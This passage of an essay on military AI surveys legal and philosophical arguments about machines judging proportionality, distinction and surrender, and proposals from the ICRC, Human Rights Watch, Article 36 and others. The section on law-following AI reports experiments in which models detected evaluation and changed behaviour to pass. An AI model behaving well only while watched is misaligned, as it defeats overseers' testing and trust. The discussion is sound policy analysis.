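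States do not agree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France regard it as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as an offer to talk. Whoever programs a weapon to recognise surrender has to pick one of these meanings, and every copy of the weapon will then apply it. This is an argument against judging surrender poorly, so it is strongest against weapons that match sensor readings to a fixed profile. Its strength against a model that can read a full description of the scene depends on how well such models perform.

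### A killing needs a human judge

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) makes a more ambitious argument in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. Law is always incomplete, he says, so someone has to judge how well an abstract rule fits a particular case. In court, judges, juries, lawyers and witnesses do this together. Due process is essentially the right to question the rule and its application, and to appeal to human understanding. Replacing those people with a program would remove that right, however accurate the program was, because human judgement is "constitutive of the system of justice". A decision to kill someone in war also applies law to a person, with more at stake than in most trials. Asaro concludes that a human must make that decision too, however well a machine might perform.

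Asaro treats this as separate from whether a machine could do the work, which he also doubts. A computer can play chess because the rules of chess need no interpretation. The ICRC's guidance on when a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities does need it. The civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, in one causal step, and must be meant to help one side against the other. The directness requirement is hard to apply to the van's driver, because he is moving shells that other men will fire.

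If software could tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier, Asaro would want armies to use it in an advisory role. He also thinks the human in the process needs time, training and information, and must be answerable for the result. Someone who has to approve a stream of targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton". He wrote this twelve years before Israeli officers described spending twenty seconds on each person Lavender had flagged.

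The comparison with courts is strained. The driver gets no hearing, lawyer or appeal whether a person or a machine decides to kill him, and the law of war lets an army shell a barracks without considering each soldier asleep inside. Asaro's treaty would require "an informed and considered human decision" about the lives at stake in every use of force. He thinks the law already implies this requirement, but existing treaties don't clearly demand it. Asaro can reply that, without an appeal, the commander's judgement is the only consideration the driver's case will get before he dies, so there is more reason to insist that she actually makes one.

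Asaro suggests that proportionality judgements are partly "constitutive", meaning that the act of judging helps set the values on each side. If judging set those values completely, there would be no right answer until a person had judged, so nobody could grade a machine's judgements. But then no commander could get proportionality wrong either, and the judges who tried Galić assumed that commanders can. It is easier to defend the milder claim that several answers may be reasonable in a hard case, and that choosing among them is a moral act that a person should have to take responsibility for.

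Asaro objects to a machine's determination in itself, but only when it leads to a killing that no human has considered. His argument would not apply to a program that could block strikes but never start one, just as it does not apply to a no-strike list. It would apply to a fixed casualty limit if officers used the limit instead of thinking. On his reading, the law requires combatants to weigh the lives an attack may take, but does not prescribe a calculation.

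### The law does not bend to fit the weapon

Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer at the University of Notre Dame, argues in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that such weapons are already illegal. She holds that the fundamental principles of international humanitarian law come from natural law, meaning moral principles that hold whatever governments decide. She also classes them as peremptory norms, which in her view no treaty, custom or interpretation can weaken. On her account, these principles require a commander to oversee operations and a human conscience to be present when someone decides to kill. A weapon that selects targets unknown to its user, without supervision, meets neither requirement. Governments cannot change the norm, so they must give up the weapon. O'Connell thinks a treaty would help educate engineers and buyers, but she does not think the law needs one.

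O'Connell argues against the familiar claim that the technology is coming anyway and that armies will ignore the law unless it adapts. Under US policy, for instance, commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but this need not mean manual control of the weapon. O'Connell considers this a weakened version of the commander's duty. She prefers four conditions from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The commander must understand the situation, be able to notice unexpected changes, keep the power to abort, and have time to think about what the attack means.

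Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, applies similar reasoning to speed. The argument, which doesn't require belief in natural law, is that an army that chooses a faster targeting system should not be able to use lack of time as an excuse for failing to verify its targets.

Many international lawyers do not believe that any legal norm is permanent. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a norm as peremptory because states as a whole accept it as one, and it allows them to replace it with another of the same rank. A bigger difficulty is that even a permanent norm needs interpreting. If the ban on excessive civilian harm could never change, a commander still would not know whether twelve civilian deaths are excessive for destroying one van of mortar shells, and a person or a machine would have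 to decide.

O'Connell's argument about conscience rules out machine determinations as such. Even if engineers learned to explain every output, she writes, the missing conscience would be "an insurmountable barrier", because a machine can only mimic compassion. But the rules on attack in Additional Protocol I do not mention conscience, and a critic could accuse her of the creative reading she warns against. She would presumably answer that natural law supplies the requirement, which will persuade only those who already accept natural law.

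Only the point about conscience makes her argument specific to machines. Her main examples of bad reinterpretation are justifications that people devised for American drone strikes outside war zones, such as the theory that the United States may attack when it considers another state "unable or unwilling" to deal with a terrorist threat. She thinks such readings cannot change the norms but can encourage violations by confusing people about what the norms require. By the same logic, an army that weakened the doubt rule would be equally wrong whether it did so in code or in a printed manual, while a no-strike list that follows the law would be fine.

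### An attacker must be able to give grounds

*Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, argues that the laws of war assume an attacker can state the facts that made her think a target was lawful. Deep-learning systems produce scores from the interaction of hundreds of millions of parameters, with no chain of inference that anyone can read. An officer who approves such a score therefore has no grounds of her own to state, and a lawyer or a court has nothing to examine.

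In the van case, the commander can say that men loaded long crates at a farm and that the enemy has been moving shells in local vans. A lawyer can then ask whether the crates could have held pipes. If the commander can offer only a score of 82, the lawyer cannot question the evidence behind it.

The ICRC applies a stricter version to autonomous weapons. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what such a weapon will do, it considers using the weapon "tantamount to blind firing", which existing law forbids. For decision-support systems, Human Rights Watch points out that the obstacle need not be technical. There may be no record of the input data, the software may be classified or a trade secret, or the officer may have had no training. If she were not allowed to see a simple points table, she would understand its output no better than a neural network's.

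This argument applies only to unexplained determinations. If the program showed the commander the footage, the intercepted message and the legal test it had applied, she could check them, and most of the objection would no longer apply. The argument also does not rule out every bad determination. A program that gave people points for changing phones and moving house could be transparent and still mark civilians for attack. Large language models will also write out reasons for almost any conclusion, and those may not be the reasons that produced it.

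A good track record is a weaker substitute for reasons when opaque software is used in war than it is in medicine. Doctors use general anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work, because long experience shows what they do. Unlike patients, enemies adapt to defeat what is used on them, and the ICRC warns in its submission that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins. Last month's error rate may therefore be a poor guide to this month's. Even a current rate covers the whole list of targets and cannot show whether the software is right about the crates in this van.

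Rules written by people mostly pass this test if someone recorded why they were adopted. A no-strike list passes more easily, since nobody has to justify sparing a hospital. An unexplained limit of 20 civilian deaths fails, even though people chose the number, because a commander who applies it can't explain to a court why 20 is acceptable any better than she could explain a score of 82.

### Someone has to answer for the judgement

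Criminal courts convict people for what they knew and intended. Suppose software rates a strike on a van as proportionate, a commander approves it on that basis, and the strike kills thirty patients in a clinic. The software cannot stand trial. The commander did not know that the harm would be excessive, and the programmers had never heard of the clinic. Although all of them contributed to the strike, no person judged whether it was proportionate, so there may be nobody to convict. Supporters of a ban conclude that the law needs a person to make that judgement.

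Asaro finds the same requirement in military command. An officer may delegate authority to a subordinate but must then supervise that subordinate, who must be able to bear responsibility. A machine cannot bear responsibility, so an officer cannot delegate authority to one. Human Rights Watch adds that secrecy, licensing terms and the role of private companies make it harder for victims to get a remedy.

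Thirty patients could also die because of an honest human mistake, and no court would convict anyone. That gap existed before AI, but software makes it easier to widen, because an army can set up its procedures so that its officers never form the belief a court would need to convict them.

The ICRC's position is somewhat at odds with the claim that nobody is responsible. It insists that a human being always decides to launch an attack, even with an autonomous weapon, and remains accountable. In practice, a prosecutor still has to prove what that person knew, and it would be unfair to punish her for failing to make a judgement that the system gave her no time to make. Asaro considers it irresponsible to design systems that predictably put people in that position, so some of the blame falls on the designers.

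This argument allows a machine's legal opinion if a person has examined it, adopted it and will answer for it. It also allows rules that people fixed in advance, provided that records show who approved them. In that respect a crude directive may be better than a sophisticated score, because it is easier to find the general who signed a limit of 20 than the people whose labels trained a program to classify rescue workers as fighters.

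### What each organisation would forbid

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty with two prohibitions. One would ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC thinks this would probably include weapons that use machine learning. The other would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC's main precedent is the landmine, which is triggered by its victim. States tried restricting mines in 1980 and again in 1996. In 1997 most of them went further and banned mines triggered by a person, while anti-vehicle mines stayed legal.

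Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would limit how long they operate, over what area and how many times they strike. Users would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off where feasible, and otherwise the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves. They could not attack the van, because it is a military objective only through the enemy's use of it and because it is parked beside a clinic. In Hart's terms, the ICRC would confine these weapons to the settled core of the law, where little interpretation is needed.

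In August, the ICRC (2026) asked states drafting elements of a possible treaty to include the ban on targeting people and the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, returned to the ban on targeting people.

The ICRC's submission recommends limits on decision-support systems but not a general ban. It recommends keeping them out of nuclear command and control, and not letting them feed target profiles or recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. For other uses, it recommends that armies use a system only for tasks for which they have tested and reviewed it, with screens that let users challenge the output. A program that labelled a strike proportionate could meet all these recommendations, as long as the commander then made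 up her own mind.

Human Rights Watch goes further. Together with Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 groups, it wants states to declare an immediate moratorium on using any AI system, generative or otherwise, "as the basis for targeting decisions". It leaves autonomous weapons to a separate treaty. The moratorium would last until states had dealt with unlawful and unreliable data, kept the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, made the systems predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and ensured that people always deliberate over life-and-death decisions. Most of these conditions concern bad or unexplained determinations, and better systems could meet them. But the requirement for human deliberation rules out leaving the decision to a machine, however good it is.

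Another campaign group, Article 36, is named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to halt AI target recommendations until rules prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. States would have to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any resulting harm. People would also have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. That right would be hard to enforce against an enemy's intelligence service, and militants would presumably be the first to claim it. The right might have more effect on technology companies, which Article 36 wants states to make responsible for protecting it.

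| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | Software that recommends targets | Software that only assesses whether a strike is lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asaro's treaty | Banned | Allowed as advice | Allowed as advice |
| ICRC's treaty | Two types banned, the rest restricted | Not covered | Not covered |
| ICRC's recommendations | Covered by its treaty proposal | Allowed with safeguards, except for two uses | Allowed if a person makes the determination |
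| Human Rights Watch's moratorium | Left to a separate treaty | Suspended if it is the basis for the decision | Unclear |
| Article 36's proposals | Covered by separate proposals | Suspended until rules exist | Not suspended, but later rules could limit it |

The word "basis" makes it unclear what the moratorium covers. An analyst might pick the van without any help from AI, and a military lawyer might then ask a chatbot whether the strike would be lawful. If the lawyer approves the strike because of the chatbot's answer, that answer is arguably part of the basis for the decision. None of these proposals covers software that sorts evidence of war crimes or counts ceasefire breaches, although such software can raise equally hard legal questions.

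The proposals do not closely match the arguments for them. The ICRC and Asaro hold that a machine's determination can never replace a person's, yet the treaties they want cover only weapons. A state could therefore accept the ICRC's whole treaty and still have software advise its commanders thousands of times a day on what counts as excessive civilian harm. The ICRC answers that existing law already obliges those commanders to judge for themselves. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 would suspend some decision support, but they rely less on principle than on opacity, speed and weak human checks, which an army could claim to have fixed.

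## The case for letting machines apply the law

Frightened, exhausted and vengeful people sometimes break the law of war, and people in a hurry can break it without meaning to. Software does not get tired or seek revenge. Supporters of automation therefore argue that a machine that checks the legality of attacks could save civilians, and that a ban on machines answering legal questions would also ban such checks.

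In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate as much of it as possible. He reasons that law is supposed to apply impartially, but the people who apply it are biased, weak-willed and easily worn out. Programmers can take their time while colleagues check the code and outsiders look for bias. He suggests that if a government wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons for revenge, autonomous weapons programmed by the government might spare more lives and interrupt the cycle of revenge.

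He also thinks critics demand too much of machines. Nobody abolishes the courts over occasional mistakes, so a machine only has to do its part of the job as well as the fallible person who does it now. B., the Israeli officer who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, made a similar comparison.

The comparison favours machines when the harm comes from a soldier's state of mind. But much of the harm Israeli officers described came from decisions senior commanders made in advance, such as the limit of 20 expected civilian deaths. Software free of anger and fatigue would still have applied that limit. Whether automation protects anyone therefore depends on which constraints go into the machine and who chooses them.

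### A weapon that can only abort

The most modest design comes from Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. It is meant to prevent disasters such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it, or a missile hitting a Red Cross building. People choose the target, as they do now. On its way there, the weapon looks for a protected emblem, such as a red cross, or for signs of surrender. It can also carry a list of the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites. The weapon aborts if it detects something protected that the planners did not expect, but it cannot choose a target of its own.

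The word "expect" limits what the design can do. The commander watching the van already knows about the clinic. If she decides that the strike is proportionate, the weapon carries on, because the red cross on the clinic's roof is expected. The abort function would help only if nobody had noticed the clinic, so it does little about bad judgement. It would not protect the driver either, since civilians do not normally wear emblems.

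An enemy could exploit the function by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that Article 37 of Additional Protocol I already forbids this kind of deception, which lawyers call perfidy. Planners could also check a suspicious site with the Red Cross and, if the emblem was false, order the strike again with the emblem marked as expected. That works better for a building than for a truck, which may have moved before the Red Cross answers. If fakes become common, crews may get used to overriding the emblem, which would endanger real ambulances.

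Enemies might also fool the image recognition. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, researchers marked stop signs to look worn, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mph speed sign. A second team found no such errors with a system that located the sign in the scene before classifying it. The team attributed the first result partly to people having cropped the pictures perfectly beforehand. The dispute is about eight years old, and Galliott and Scholz called for more research. They want armies to share the code and the training images so that outsiders can find weaknesses, although hostile outsiders would find them too.

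False refusals may be a bigger obstacle to adoption. Suppose an army fires 10,000 guided weapons, 20 of which are heading for protected sites that nobody noticed. An abort function that recognises 90 percent of such sites, and wrongly detects one in 1 percent of the other strikes, would prevent 18 strikes on protected sites and stop about 100 other attacks. That may be a good trade, but roughly five out of six aborts would be false alarms. Some would leave a mortar firing at a town, and an aborted missile could still cause harm where it comes down. Crews who had seen a few false alarms might well ask for a way to turn the function off.

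Galliott and Scholz complain that campaigners want a complete ban on AI in weapons, which would forbid even this abort function. That would be a strong objection to a complete ban, but the main proposals are narrower. A missile aimed by a person does not become an autonomous weapon just because it can abort, and the ICRC itself wants autonomous weapons to disable themselves when nobody can switch them off. A treaty would threaten the abort function only if it covered every legal determination by a machine, including that a building is a hospital.

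### Machines that apply the whole test

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a much more ambitious design, the "ethical governor". As Galliott and Scholz describe it, one part of a robot generates a possible action and another, the constraint interpreter, checks it against encoded rules. These come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and engineers write them in a formal logic that can express what is forbidden, permitted or obligatory. The robot may use force only if the action satisfies every constraint that applies.

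For the van, the constraints might be that it is inside the authorised area, that it is a military objective and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. If any of these is false, the governor withholds force. The logic is easy to check, but some other procedure has to supply the true or false value for "excessive". Galliott and Scholz think reasoning about everything the law permits is prone to error, especially where rules conflict. They also point out that such a design is meant both to withhold force and to make sure that a robot carries out attacks that are ethically obligatory.

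In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers show how a machine might obtain a value for "excessive". In their hypothetical system, machine-learning modules make predictions about possible attacks, and a separate set of explicit rules then applies the legal tests.

The learning modules first list the available attacks, each of which combines a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. They then predict the possible results of each attack and how likely each result is. A model trained on people's ratings of sample results scores each predicted result for military advantage and for harm to civilians. Weighting the scores by probability gives each attack an expected military advantage, MA, and an expected incidental harm, IH.

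The system then applies three main tests.

- Proportionality: an attack is legal only if IH/MA ≤ p, where p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage.
- Choice of target: if two attacks offer about the same MA, the system selects the one with the lower IH.
- Minimisation: the system selects the attack with the lowest IH/MA.

Other filters remove attacks that would break a weapons treaty or fail to meet the commander's goals. The system ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

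Suppose, with invented scores, that striking the van on an open road has a military advantage (MA) of 10 and an incidental harm (IH) of 1, so the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.10. Following the van to the mortars and striking everything there has an MA of 60 and an IH of 3, a ratio of 0.05. If the threshold p is 0.2, both attacks are proportionate, but the minimisation test permits only the second, even though the first would harm fewer civilians. A commander may lawfully decide that destroying the mortars is worth the additional harm, but the Protocol does not oblige her to. Kwik and colleagues mean to leave her free to reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. As written, their formula requires her to reject it, and every machine that used the formula would apply the same requirement.

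Choosing a value for p is another difficulty, because neither the paper nor the Protocol provides one. Any value would also be meaningless without the rating scale. If raters in one army score a patient's death as a harm of 1 and raters in another score it as 5, the same p will permit very different attacks.

Kwik and colleagues defend the hybrid partly because its legal tests are transparent, even if the neural networks that supply the estimates are not. They argue that the law sets no rigid standard for how commanders estimate advantage and harm. But the transparent part is mostly arithmetic, and most of the contested judgement is in the estimates. A lawyer could see that 0.05 is less than 0.2 but not be able to find out why the harm score is 3.

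The paper calls its design, which is unbuilt and untested, deliberately optimistic. It acknowledges that telling fighters from civilians may remain very difficult, but predicts that machines will manage easier tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones. The paper shows that engineers can arrange the legal tests into a program, but not that the program would give good answers.

### Software that refuses illegal instructions

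Both of these designs need engineers to translate law into formal rules. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that this is no longer necessary because AI models can read laws in ordinary language. They propose that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, should refuse illegal instructions. An agent would find the relevant law, reason about it, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Current models' performance on legal tests matters a great deal here, but the proposal is meant for more capable systems than existed when it was written.

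O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about AI agents in government. A ruler who wants something illegal done usually needs many people to do it, and some of them may refuse. A ruler with a government staffed by what they call "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal whatever the law requires, would not face that obstacle. The threat of a later lawsuit is a weak deterrent because immunity rules often protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore want governments to verify that an agent will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving it any power. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, are more tentative and call the technology "plausibly desirable".

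This idea is attractive when applied to targeting. Some opponents of autonomous weapons object that a machine cannot refuse an illegal order, which suggests they would worry less about one that could. But someone has to decide how illegal an order must be before the machine refuses it. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider several possible triggers, including manifestly unlawful orders, orders that breach IHL in some other way, orders that breach the rules of engagement, and even immoral orders.

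Human soldiers face a similar question, which Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* examines for orders that involve autonomous systems. The statute of the International Criminal Court allows a soldier who commits a war crime on orders to use them as a defence only if, among other things, they were not manifestly unlawful. An order to kill shipwrecked survivors, the case that the GenAI.mil chatbot got right, is manifestly unlawful. A machine that refused only such orders would need little legal judgement, but it would let the van strike go ahead. To refuse every breach of IHL, it would have to decide whether twelve deaths are excessive and whether anyone still doubts what is in the crates.

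It also matters whose reading of the law the machine follows. An agent that kept up with the US Law of War Manual would have adopted the presumption of civilian status as soon as the Pentagon published it in 2023, but it would adopt any mistake in the manual just as quickly.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that engineers can reliably build such an agent. If it follows only the letter of the law, it may look for loopholes. An agent forbidden to approve strikes on hospitals might approve a strike on the power line that keeps a hospital running. To follow the spirit of the law, it has to work out what each rule is for, which brings back the disputes about values that the law was supposed to settle.

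A more serious worry is that an agent might obey the law only while someone is testing it. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which capable models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that AI agents may not follow the law by default. Hernandez Delgado recommends designing tests to catch this behaviour, and monitoring and restricting agents after deployment. An army would struggle to make an exercise indistinguishable from a war, so it could not be sure that a machine that refused illegal orders in training would also refuse them in combat.

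### Orders written as code

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) presents a different approach, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It confines the machine to what named people have authorised, rather than relying on the machine's general understanding of law.

A defence ministry first registers each autonomous system and records which officer is accountable for it. A planner then writes the mission plan in the usual military format and pairs paragraphs of the plan with rules that a computer can apply. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A legal officer reviews the result. Before the system acts, a component called the legal interlock compares the proposed act with the rules and either allows it, denies it or escalates it to an identified commander. For some kinds of attack, the interlocks of several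 officers must all allow the act before the system can use force.

If the machine loses radio contact, an onboard chip still enforces the rules, and the machine's authority lapses once it reaches the plan's limits on area, time or target type. The system keeps a record of each verdict. If someone changes the AI model after its legal review, the next check should detect the change and reduce or withdraw the machine's authority.

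Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search and rescue drone in the mountains. The drone checks every manoeuvre on board against four rules and sends its records back once it regains contact. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. A rule about where a drone may fly is much easier to write than a rule about excessive harm, so the example does not address the hardest part of targeting law.

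The interlock mainly compares an attack with the plan, so a bad plan can pass. If a planner sets a limit of 20 civilian deaths, the chip will enforce it even if it is too high. The architecture can attach legislation and court decisions to a plan, but someone still has to turn a word like "excessive" into a condition. The interlock also rejects intelligence files whose source or integrity it cannot verify. This check can show that nobody has altered the drone footage, but not that the crates contain shells.

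Requiring several officers' interlocks to agree is a good defence against a hacker who has taken over one of them, but if they all apply rules written the day before, no officer needs to look at the van. Blycha and colleagues see this as a way to apply the commander's judgement at machine speed. The ICRC's objection to relying on advance instructions would also apply.

The record is the architecture's best feature. The public learned of the changes to Lavender's threshold only from anonymous testimony. Under this architecture, a dated document would show the threshold and an officer's name, and an investigator could read it if the army gave her access.

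### Refusing and authorising

The main difference between these designs is that a one-way design can only withhold force, while a two-way design can also authorise an attack that passes the check.

| Design | What it checks | What happens after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Galliott and Scholz's abort function | Unexpected emblems, protected sites and signs of surrender | A strike that people ordered continues |
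| Arkin's governor | Encoded law and rules of engagement | The robot may carry out its own proposed attack |
| Kwik and colleagues' hybrid | Numerical versions of the legal tests | The system ranks the attack among its lawful options, and a fully autonomous version can carry it out |
| Law-following AI | Laws in ordinary language | The agent carries out the instruction |
| Autonomy Under Law | The mission plan and other instruments, written as rules | The system may act without asking anyone |

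If a one-way check misses a hospital, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the check, whereas a two-way check that makes the same mistake may permit an attack that no person chose. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but only while people continue to judge targets as carefully as before. If a crew starts to assume that the weapon will catch any mistake, they will treat the lack of an abort as a kind of permission, and a one-way check can then work like a two-way one without any change to the code.

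The same program for calculating whether harm is excessive could block strikes that officers propose, or it could approve strikes that another program proposes. The legal reasoning is identical in both cases, and only the program's connection to the weapon differs.

A machine that refuses unlawful attacks has to determine which attacks are unlawful, so a ban on machine legal determinations would also remove this safeguard, which is awkward for the ban's supporters. A treaty could avoid the problem by forbidding machines to use force based on their own determinations while letting them withhold it. That would protect the abort function and still rule out a hybrid that attacks by itself. Law-following AI and Autonomy Under Law would fall on either side of the line, depending on whether a person had already judged the attack.

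Even a machine that can only refuse has some power over the law. If a commander can override it, its refusal is only advice, which she can ignore if she is set on an illegal attack. If nobody can override it, its refusal is final, which comes close to the absolute authority that Bishop Hoadly warned about, and a mistaken refusal might prevent her from defending a town. A final refusal may be tolerable for the abort function, because a red cross is fairly easy to recognise and she can send another weapon, but it is much harder to accept from a machine that decides what is excessive.

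### Good enough law and the freedom not to fire

MacIntosh answers the objection that law is too ambiguous for machines. He imagines a machine judge that picks at random among the interpretations the parties put forward, then searches past cases for statements that support its choice. If it can build a valid argument, it announces the verdict. Otherwise, it tries another interpretation. People who did not know the choice was random might find the verdicts perfectly plausible. MacIntosh argues that law is only ever "good enough" and concludes that machines can produce law that meets that standard.

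He applies the same thinking to war with an imaginary program called WebGeneral. Platoon leaders would enter their assessments of the risk to soldiers, the risk to civilians and the importance of the target, and the program would authorise or refuse the mission. He thinks an automated general would be easier to build than an automated soldier, because computers are better at applying rules than at recognising objects. But the platoon leaders' assessments would already contain much of the difficult judgement. If a platoon leader forgot about a clinic and reported a low risk to civilians, WebGeneral could not detect the mistake.

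The coin flip also makes the machine's choices harder to investigate. Two reasonable commanders may disagree about identical vans, but an investigator can ask each of them why. MacIntosh's machine would produce an argument for its choice, but that argument would not be the reason it chose. He also suggests that ideas of law and morality should perhaps evolve as people try to reproduce them in machines. Anyone who fears that software will change the rules it applies could cite this as an admission.

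MacIntosh concedes that a person sometimes ought to break the law, and that a machine which obeyed it blindly would not fully understand what law is. A machine that took full part in the legal system would therefore also need moral judgement.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even while assuming that such weapons would follow the law of war at least as well as a human soldier. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires it. They cite a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which Orwell had an enemy soldier in view and could legally have shot him, but did not, partly because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers.

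A weapon that attacks every lawful target, they argue, removes that possibility. War could go from using some of the force the law permits to using all of it, and the people targeted would have no hope that someone might decide to spare them. Critics reply that human freedom includes the freedom to be cruel, and that soldiers' anger kills civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that their case rests on the ability to choose, whatever the motive. They therefore do not have to show that soldiers are kind on balance, but a civilian might reasonably prefer a predictable machine to a soldier who is free to show mercy or to murder.

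An army could also program restraint, for example by forbidding its weapons to attack soldiers who pose no immediate threat. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that this would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to do it, and the weapons would still be following programmed rules. Their objection barely applies to the abort function, which leaves the soldier free to hold fire and adds another way for the attack to be stopped. They also object less to decision-support software, because the officer can still say no, even if she rarely does.

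They accept that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, that could outweigh the loss of human choice. In their view, a state that wants to use such a weapon should have to show, ideally in a weapons review, that the weapon would improve compliance with the law enough to justify removing the person who could have decided not to fire.

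## The case for relying on existing law and state control

The law of war applies to a strike on the van whether the commander found it with binoculars or on a ranked list. The United States and Russia, which have both opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, argue that existing law is enough. They say the law applies to every attack, commanders are responsible for the tools they use, and states decide what the law means, as they always have.

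One advantage of relying on existing law is its breadth. The ICRC's proposed treaty would not cover a commander's use of a chatbot to assess whether a strike is proportionate, but the existing proportionality rule covers the strike however she made that assessment.

In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, argues that targeting software doesn't change what the law requires, but does change what a commander needs to do to comply. She writes about counterfire, in which artillery shoots back at enemy guns before they can move. Software such as Maven can help find the guns and recommend a response. The US manual directs commanders to assess the available information in good faith. If a tool makes more information available, a commander who never learned to use the tool may fall short of that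 standard.

Ezekannagha's main condition is that operators can edit or override the software's fire commands. Otherwise, she says, the system effectively makes the legal determination, even if a person formally approves it. She also wants units to check the system's data regularly, put named people in charge of it, and specify who may change no-strike lists or the settings for estimating civilian harm. Under the same practice, lowering the threshold in a system like Lavender would require an authorised officer's approval.

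Counterfire is a favourable example because an enemy gun, unlike a delivery van, is a military objective by its nature. Ezekannagha also concedes that badly maintained settings could cause violations across a whole force even when each commander acts in good faith, which is a difficulty for a position that relies on holding individual commanders to account.

### Weapons reviews

When states were negotiating Additional Protocol I, some proposed an international body to assess new weapons. The idea won little support, so Article 36 leaves each state to review its own. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States, which never ratified the Protocol, conducts reviews under its own policy.

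Reviewers look at the weapon's normal or expected use. They check whether a treaty bans it outright, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether soldiers can direct it at military objectives and limit its effects. A rifle passes because soldiers can use it lawfully, even though one could also use it to commit murder. A review can therefore stop an army from buying a weapon whose normal use would be unlawful, but it does not assess each attack.

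Decision-support software is harder to classify. A program that ranks buildings as possible targets does not injure anyone by itself, so a government could conclude that it is not a weapon and needs no review. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), recommend a "functional approach" that avoids arguing over whether the software is a weapon. Reviewers would ask whether international law regulates what the software does, and then whether an army can use it within those rules. Since Article 57 regulates how attackers verify targets, software that helps verify them would get a review. But Goussac and Liivoja present this as good practice, and a state that reads Article 36 narrowly could decline to do the review.

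Such a review would still be difficult. Reviewers need to foresee what the software will do, but machine learning can be unreliable and hard to explain. The company that built the software may have the best data on its performance and commercial reasons not to share them. Developers also keep updating software, but armies designed their reviews for equipment they buy once.

Changing a setting can matter as much as updating the software. Suppose the army in the invented city reviewed its software at the strict cut-off and later switched to the loose one. The reviewers' conclusion would no longer apply to how the army was using the software. To prevent this, the reviewers would have to approve a range of settings and require a new review for any setting outside it.

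Reviews also tend to be secret. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states could disclose how they conduct them, even if they cannot reveal the results. That would help other governments judge whether a review was serious, but they still would not know how much doubt the reviewers had accepted.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has an additional policy for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from this directive. The department also cites a special review, in which senior officials examine an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment.

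The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It also exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review, including supervised systems that target equipment to defend bases against sudden or massed attacks (DefenseScoop, 2023). For other weapons, officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole.

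In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one or officials had waived the requirement. A lack of proposals would suggest caution, while waivers would suggest that the review was easy to avoid. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual revisions would help the policy keep up with the technology, and would also give each administration a regular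 opportunity to change what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgment.

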